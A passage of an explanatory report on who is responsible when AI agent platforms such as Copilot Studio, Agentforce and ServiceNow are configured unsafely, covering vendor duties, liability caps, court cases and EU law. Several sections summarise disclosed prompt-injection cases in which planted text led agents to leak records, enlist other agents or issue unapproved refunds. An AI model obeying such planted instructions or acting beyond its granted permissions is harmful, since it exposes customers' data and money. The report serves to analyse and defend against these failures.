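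Defaults can't explain every agent that lacks authentication. Microsoft says that some makers turn it off for testing or think it's optional. In the same article, Microsoft is inconsistent about whose credentials tools use by default. It says that certain tools default to the maker's credentials, but also that tools default to the end user's. A company should therefore check which credentials its own agents use.

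Defaults also help to explain missing approval steps, since Token Security notes that production agents have no human approval unless someone builds it in.

**Agent makers outside the IT department** are a plausible cause of misconfigurations, but the evidence is mixed. Microsoft says low-code platforms let non-technical users deploy agents without a central security review. Consistent with this, many of the ten misconfigurations it lists begin with a maker choosing the quickest option. Microsoft has responded with warnings and new controls. In July 2026, its roadmap listed a feature in development that would prevent makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as the maker's own credentials.

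But people with technical training make similar mistakes. The setups in *Scanning the Harness* were for coding agents, so developers probably wrote most of them. Developers probably also left the valid keys found in MCP configuration files on GitHub. No study appears to compare agents built by IT staff with agents built by people outside IT on the same platform, but the lack of a review may matter more than the maker's job.

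**Unclear ownership** has more survey evidence behind it, though some headlines exaggerate it. According to Baron's report, no single team owns agents' identity and access. Security teams led in 28% of organizations, developers in 21%, IT in 19% and identity teams in 9%. Most companies have therefore assigned the job, but to different teams, and only 9% reported no clear owner.

The gap seems to be more in procedures and in individual agents. SecurityBrief reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 78% of organizations have no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Arrakis's chief executive says nobody removes an unused agent because "in most companies nobody owns it". The large number of idle agents fits this explanation, but people could also be trying an agent once and forgetting it. None of these sources compares the settings of agents that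 have owners with those that don't.

Microsoft's outage warnings and ServiceNow's rule for upgraded installations show that vendors worry about policies that break working agents. We can't infer from this how many administrators avoid strict settings for the same reason. Obsidian offers a believable but hypothetical example of a manager who gives an Agentforce agent broad access to avoid permission errors, means to narrow it later and forgets.

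A related cause is that good settings take work. In Baron's survey, about a third of respondents didn't know how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication or credentials for a typical agent. Of those who gave an estimate, three-quarters said at least a day and 40% said at least four days. At four days each, 50 agents would take 200 working days. Baron suggests that a shared account or a long-lived key may then become a practical shortcut. This is reasonable, but the survey didn't test whether organizations with more work took more shortcuts.

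**Licence cost** is the explanation with the least evidence. Some controls cost extra, but there doesn't seem to be any survey data on whether companies went without them for that reason. Cost might explain why a Copilot Studio customer has no record of tool calls, since getting one requires Agent 365, but it can't explain why a maker turned off a sign-in requirement that was already on.

### The missing figures

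The most important number would be the share of high-stakes actions that pass an approval step. No public figure for it appears to exist, for any of the five platforms or for agents in general. Several simpler figures also seem to be missing:

| Missing figure | Nearest public evidence |
|---|---|
| Share of high-stakes actions that a person approves | 53% of organizations in Baron use approval for at least some of them |
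| Share of Copilot Studio agents that run with the maker's credentials | Microsoft lists it among ten common problems |
| Share of Copilot Studio agents that require no sign-in | Efrat and Ben Chaim found thousands of open agents across several platforms |
| Share of tenants with a data policy that blocks any connector | None |
| Share of AgentCore gateways with a policy engine that enforces its decisions | None |
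| Share of agents whose tool calls someone logs | None |

Vendors could probably produce most of these figures from their own records. Microsoft already counts agents in use, and AWS's systems have to track whether a policy engine is in log-only or enforcing mode. Vendors could publish the totals without identifying any customer.

The share of actions that are high-stakes is hard to compare across companies, because each company sets its own threshold for what counts as high-stakes. A vendor could compare its customers only if they all marked these actions in the same way.

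A company can calculate on its own what share of these payments have a recorded approval. Suppose the retailer's refund service made 2,100 agent-requested payments above $500 in November and has a supervisor's approval on record for 2,037 of them. The share is 97%, and someone should find out how the other 63 went through. The count should start from the payments, including gift cards and store credit, because a count of approvals would not reveal payments made without one.

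## Who is responsible when a platform is configured unsafely?

Suppose one of those 63 payments without a recorded approval was a $900 refund to the wrong person. The maker had left out the approval step, the administrator hadn't blocked direct access to the payment service, and the platform had shown neither of them a warning. The retailer wants to know who should have prevented the payment and who has to bear the loss. The answers may differ, because a company that could easily have prevented the loss may have a contract that frees it from paying.

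### How cloud vendors divide the duties

Shared responsibility is the division of security duties between a platform vendor and its customer. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the usual cloud division to agents. AWS is responsible for "security of the cloud", meaning the infrastructure that runs its services, while the customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", which includes what it builds there and who can use it.

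AWS divides responsibility for incident response in the same way. According to its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service, and customers respond to those on their own side. AWS would have to act if a fault in the service exposed the retailer's data, while the retailer would have to act if the agent used valid permissions to pay the wrong person.

How Microsoft divides responsibility with its customers depends on the product. It distinguishes three parts of an AI system: the platform (the model and its training), the application (plugins, design and safety systems) and usage (staff training, access and data governance). For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including its plugins. It shares that responsibility with customers who build on Azure AI. Microsoft says customers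 always manage how their own organization uses AI and have "full responsibility" for training their staff.

Copilot Studio only partly fits this scheme. Microsoft runs the software, but the retailer's maker designs the application by choosing the agent's tools and writing its instructions. The maker may be a customer-service employee who is unfamiliar with the scheme.

SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, reads Microsoft's description of Agent 365 as making the customer responsible for "agent actions taken under human authority". It considers this reasonable but not settled. For example, it's unclear whether an agent acts under human authority when a stranger's email starts it at 2 a.m.

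Google Cloud prefers the term "shared fate". It promises to help customers with their share of the work by providing secure templates and advice, but that promise doesn't make Google liable for a bad refund. Google's Secure AI Framework also divides AI risks between companies that create models and companies that use them.

Salesforce is the most direct in assigning responsibility to the customer. Under its AI acceptable use policy, updated on August 5, 2025, the "Customer is responsible for determining if its use of these technologies is safe" (Salesforce, 2025). *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns*, a Salesforce training page, adds that the customer's administrator controls an agent's guardrails and that the customer's leadership typically approves them.

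ServiceNow's agent documentation is less explicit about who is responsible. Its *Agentic AI security and governance*, updated on April 23, 2026, describes controls that limit who can invoke agents and what data they can access, and that help organizations oversee them. Customers have to set most of these controls. ServiceNow also offers an app that checks whether a customer's installation is ready for AI agents, according to its *Governance and admin safeguards*.

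### Five parties behind one refund

Responsibility for the complaints agent needs to be divided more finely than between vendor and customer. Another company may have trained the model, and the retailer may have hired a consultant, or implementation partner, to build the agent. Within the retailer, the maker and the administrator also have different jobs.

| Party | Main duties | A failure it could prevent |
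|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Train the model to resist planted instructions and publish its known limits | The model follows a hidden line in a complaint |
| Platform vendor | Enforce customers' rules, fix flaws and choose safe defaults | The platform lets through a call that a policy forbids |
| Administrator | Limit connectors and accounts, and keep logs | The agent reaches the payment service directly |
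| Maker | Choose the tools, narrow the trigger and add the approval step | Nobody reviews a $900 refund |
| Implementation partner | Build safe actions and explain their limits to the customer | A packaged refund action works on any customer's order |

This is a practical division, and a contract may assign the duties differently. More than one party can fail at once. If a model follows a hidden instruction and issues a $900 refund, the model has failed, but an approval step could still have stopped the payment.

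Salesforce requires partners who package Agentforce actions for other companies to make their agents ask the user for confirmation before changing a customer company's data or sending email on the user's behalf. Partners must also treat text from a model as untrusted and check it before other code uses it. But if an action needs stronger authentication than Salesforce's minimum, the customer has to set that up. A partner could therefore meet every requirement and still deliver an agent whose authentication is too weak for a retailer's $900 refunds, because the retailer never told the partner how much risk it would accept.

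Smaller companies often pay an outside firm, called a managed service provider, to run their IT. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* warns that these clients tend to assume the provider is handling AI risks too. At a small retailer, the provider may be the only party that has opened the agent's settings. The contract should name who can change the agent's refund limit and who has to respond to an alert at night.

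### Salesforce's rule that a person must decide

Salesforce's AI policy prohibits customers from using its AI in an automated process that makes decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" unless a person makes the final decision and considers factors other than the AI's recommendation. The customer must also be open about the AI's role and give the people affected a right to an explanation. For payday lending, the policy bars automated decision-making even if a person makes the final decision.

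It is uncertain whether this covers the cracked television. Refusing a refund that the law requires has a legal effect, even for a $9 kettle. But Salesforce sells Agentforce for customer service, so it probably doesn't expect a person to decide every refund. The retailer would be safest if it let the agent grant small refunds and had an employee decide every refusal.

If the rule applies, an approval step alone may not satisfy it. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary and clicks "approve" has made the final decision, but hasn't considered anything beyond the recommendation.

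Salesforce's rule is a contractual ban that the software doesn't enforce, although the company's training page describes it as something AI "can't" do. A maker can give an agent a refund tool with no approval step, and Agentforce will run it. Under the policy, a violation is a material breach of the customer's main contract, which is usually grounds for ending a contract. CIO Dive reported in 2023 that violators of an earlier version could lose their license.

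Salesforce would first have to learn of the violation, which takes place inside the customer's own systems. It doesn't appear to have announced cutting off any customer for breaking this rule. The rule may matter most after something has gone wrong, when Salesforce can argue that the customer was in breach.

Other vendors' terms can also bind the retailer. Microsoft's *Application Card* requires Copilot Studio customers to follow Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI services. ServiceNow applies Microsoft's code of conduct and high-risk use terms to customers whose ServiceNow features run on Azure AI, so an administrator who has dealt only with ServiceNow may have to read Microsoft's terms too.

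### The argument that customers are responsible

Unlike the vendor, the retailer knows its business well enough to judge how large a routine refund is, which clerks to trust, and how many complaints arrive on a normal night. It also chooses the agent's permissions and keeps the savings when the agent replaces manual work.

Making vendors such as Microsoft cover the loss from every bad refund could also leave the retailer with little reason to spend a week setting limits.

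People at the vendors tend to favor this argument. Wright, ServiceNow's chief innovation officer, calls securing AI "a strategy and a people problem". The page for Salesforce's podcast *The Importance of Human in the Loop for Agentforce* attributes unpredictable agent behavior mostly to a lack of guardrails.

This is partly true, but it's a convenient position for a company that sells the platform. A customer can add guardrails only where the vendor supports them. However well the retailer understands refunds, it can't set a fixed limit on refund amounts in an ordinary Copilot Studio data policy.

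### The argument that vendors are responsible

Vendors choose the default settings and sell to people who are unlikely to question those settings. When Salesforce announced Agentforce, chief executive Marc Benioff said customers wouldn't have to be experts in language models and called the product "AI for the rest of us", according to MarTech. Aisha Hasan, a product manager at Microsoft, says the company is giving AI tools to people "with little to no technical background". Vendors that advertise this way can't reasonably expect every buyer to understand how one agent passes its permissions to another.

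Vendors also promote agents that work without a human in the loop. Mitchell (2025) notes in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that Microsoft has published many such examples built with Copilot Studio, including a customer-service agent by the consulting firm McKinsey. Researchers then showed that a Copilot Studio customer-service agent could expose complete Salesforce records, and Microsoft patched the problem.

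The history of cloud storage also supports this argument. For years, companies left files on AWS open to the public by mistake, and under shared responsibility they were responsible for those mistakes. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access to all new storage "buckets" by default. Customers were still responsible for their settings, but they had to deliberately choose to expose a new bucket.

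In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a principle that helps decide between the two arguments. Suppose 5,000 customers have an unsafe setting, and each customer's administrator needs an hour to find, understand and change it. Together they would spend 5,000 hours on a problem that the vendor could largely prevent by changing the default once. The vendor can't do the same for refund limits, which differ from customer to customer.

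By this principle, the vendor is mainly responsible for an unsafe default, and the customer is mainly responsible for a missing refund limit. However, if the vendor makes a default stricter, it can break agents that already work.

### Four disclosed cases

Security researchers reported all four of these cases to the vendors:

| Case | What was unsafe | What the vendor changed | What it left to customers |
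|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, November 2025 | A default setting | Its documentation | Changing the setting |
| ServiceNow, January 2026 | A software flaw | The software | Installing the update, if they host the software themselves |
| Copilot Studio, January 2026 | A software flaw | The service | No action |
| Agentforce, September 2025 to September 2026 | Weak separation between data and instructions | Several platform controls | Listing trusted web addresses and limiting agents' access |

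By default, ServiceNow's agents could find and enlist one another, so text planted by an attacker could lead to actions the user never requested. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni called this "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow agreed that the system was working as intended. It left the behavior unchanged and clarified the risks in its documentation, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*.

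Customers could have changed the settings, so ServiceNow can argue that doing so was their responsibility. But Costello also said the settings were easy to overlook, and a warning in the documentation helps only the administrators who read it. ServiceNow was in the best position to prevent the problem. For example, it could have kept agent discovery on for agents that only read data and turned it off for agents that can change records.

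A separate flaw in ServiceNow's software could have let someone who hadn't signed in act as a legitimate user. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), its entry in the public catalog of software flaws, lists two affected components, Now Assist AI Agents and the Virtual Agent API. CyberScoop reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni found the flaw in October 2025, and on October 30 ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts. ServiceNow also gave patches to partners and to customers who host the software themselves, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

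The argument for customer responsibility is very weak here. A retailer with a perfect access list would still have been exposed, because the software would have treated the intruder as someone on it. Narrow permissions could have reduced the damage but not prevented the intrusion. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a mistake vendors regularly warn their customers against.

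Customers who hosted the software themselves had to install the patch once it was available. ServiceNow disclosed the flaw publicly on January 12, 2026, 74 days after it fixed most of the installations it hosted. A customer who ignored the patch after that date would share responsibility.

In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Copilot Studio that could expose sensitive information to someone without permission to see it. The flaw's entry in MITRE's catalog, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated January 22. Capsule Security had reported the problem on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, according to Claw Times. Microsoft made the fix within its own service, so customers had nothing to install, longform.social reports.

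An automatic fix protects customers who have no IT department, but they have to trust that it works. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaving. If that's right, a retailer that followed Microsoft's advice by taking no further action was still at risk. Its only protection would have been to limit in advance what the agent could read and where it could send data.

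Researchers reported several problems in Agentforce that shared a weakness: an agent could treat text from an outsider as an instruction. On September 8, 2025, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for all customers. Administrators had to add every outside address their agents needed, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that its patches kept agents' output from going to untrusted addresses (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*).

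In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed another Agentforce problem along with its Copilot Studio findings, and OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records both. The weaknesses were similar, but Microsoft had listed its case as a flaw in its own product, while Salesforce said its case depended on the customer's configuration, according to longform.social. Yet Salesforce fixed the reported scenario and turned on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions, Claw Times reports. It's hard to blame a problem entirely on the customer's configuration if the vendor can fix it by changing a default.

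Five months later, Zenity disclosed a gap in the control that Salesforce had introduced in 2025. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity told Salesforce about it in June and that Salesforce fixed it on August 18. No administrator could have closed this gap in Salesforce's software, even with a perfect list of trusted addresses. But Zenity noted that an attacker could have obtained anything the agent's lookup tool could access, so the amount of data that could leak depended on each customer's permissions.

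In the four cases, customers' configuration choices explain how much damage was possible better than they explain what caused it. These cases may make vendors look worse than they are, because researchers look for weaknesses that affect many companies and get more attention for finding them. Catalogs of software flaws don't include individual customers' mistakes, such as a retailer forgetting to set a refund limit.

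### What a company owes its own customers

Someone harmed by the retailer's agent will normally make a claim against the retailer, no matter who built the platform. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

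The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information, but its reasoning applies easily to an agent. If the complaints agent tells a customer that a $900 refund is on its way, the retailer probably can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot's supplier owed Air Canada anything.

US law is similar. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault or that they took reasonable care. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a person can form a contract with an "electronic agent", a program that acts without anyone reviewing what it does. An email in which the agent accepts an offer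 may therefore bind the retailer.

An employee who builds a faulty agent with the company's approved tools is unlikely to have to pay for the harm it causes. Employers are generally liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, and this would usually count as one.

### Can the company recover the loss from its vendor?

The retailer would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract or some other legal duty. If the agent issued a refund that its permissions allowed, the platform probably worked as promised, in which case the vendor owes nothing.

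Even when a vendor is at fault, its contract usually limits what it has to pay. The standard agreements of AWS and Salesforce generally cap liability at about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and they exclude lost profits. Suppose the retailer pays $60,000 a year and a flaw in the platform leads to a data breach that costs it $2 million. The retailer could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap.

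Vendors promise to defend customers against some claims over AI, mainly copyright claims. That would help if an agent's text infringed a copyright, but not if the agent paid the wrong person. A consultant's contract often caps the consultant's liability too, so the retailer should compare that cap with what the agent could lose in one night.

A liability cap binds only the parties who agreed to it, so other people may be able to sue a vendor directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent because its software did part of their work of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, the judge let it go forward as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether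 Workday had discriminated.

The case suggests that a vendor takes on more legal risk when its product makes decisions than when it only stores records. But the case rests on employment discrimination law, and a shopper who was refused a refund has no equally clear legal route. No court ruling or enforcement action from 2026 appears to have settled who pays when a company configures an agent unsafely on one of the five platforms.

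Regulators have dealt with a similar question in cloud computing. In 2019, an intruder used a misconfigured firewall to take data on about 100 million people that the bank Capital One stored on AWS. A US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million the following year. The fine shows that a company keeps its legal duties when it stores data with a cloud vendor. Because the regulator supervises banks, the fine doesn't mean that AWS was blameless.

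### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act divides duties between "providers", who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and "deployers", who use one in their work. A retailer that has a consultant build its agent and puts it into service under its own name may be both.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public services. The complaints agent probably isn't high-risk, because handling refunds isn't on the list, but an agent that screens job applications for the same retailer almost certainly is.

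For a high-risk system, the provider has to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can understand and override its output, and stop the agent. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. A supervisor who can see the agent's recommendations but isn't allowed to reject them wouldn't meet this standard.

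Deployers also have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. By default, Copilot Studio keeps transcripts and Agent 365 keeps records for only 30 days.

A company can take on the provider's duties without intending to. If it uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, the change of purpose can make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The platform vendor may then owe it information and technical help, but the company has to show that the system complies.

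These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so a company should check the date in the current text of the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required chatbots, including refund agents, to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. Salesforce's policy already required its customers to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

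The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, may matter more for the refund agent. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Salesforce's rule uses almost the same words. When the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually ask for human intervention. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who approves whatever the agent recommends may not count as meaningful human involvement.

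A new EU product liability directive covers software that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It will let individuals claim compensation from the maker of defective software for injury, property damage, or the loss of personal data files. The retailer couldn't use it to recover a mistaken $900 refund, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by businesses.
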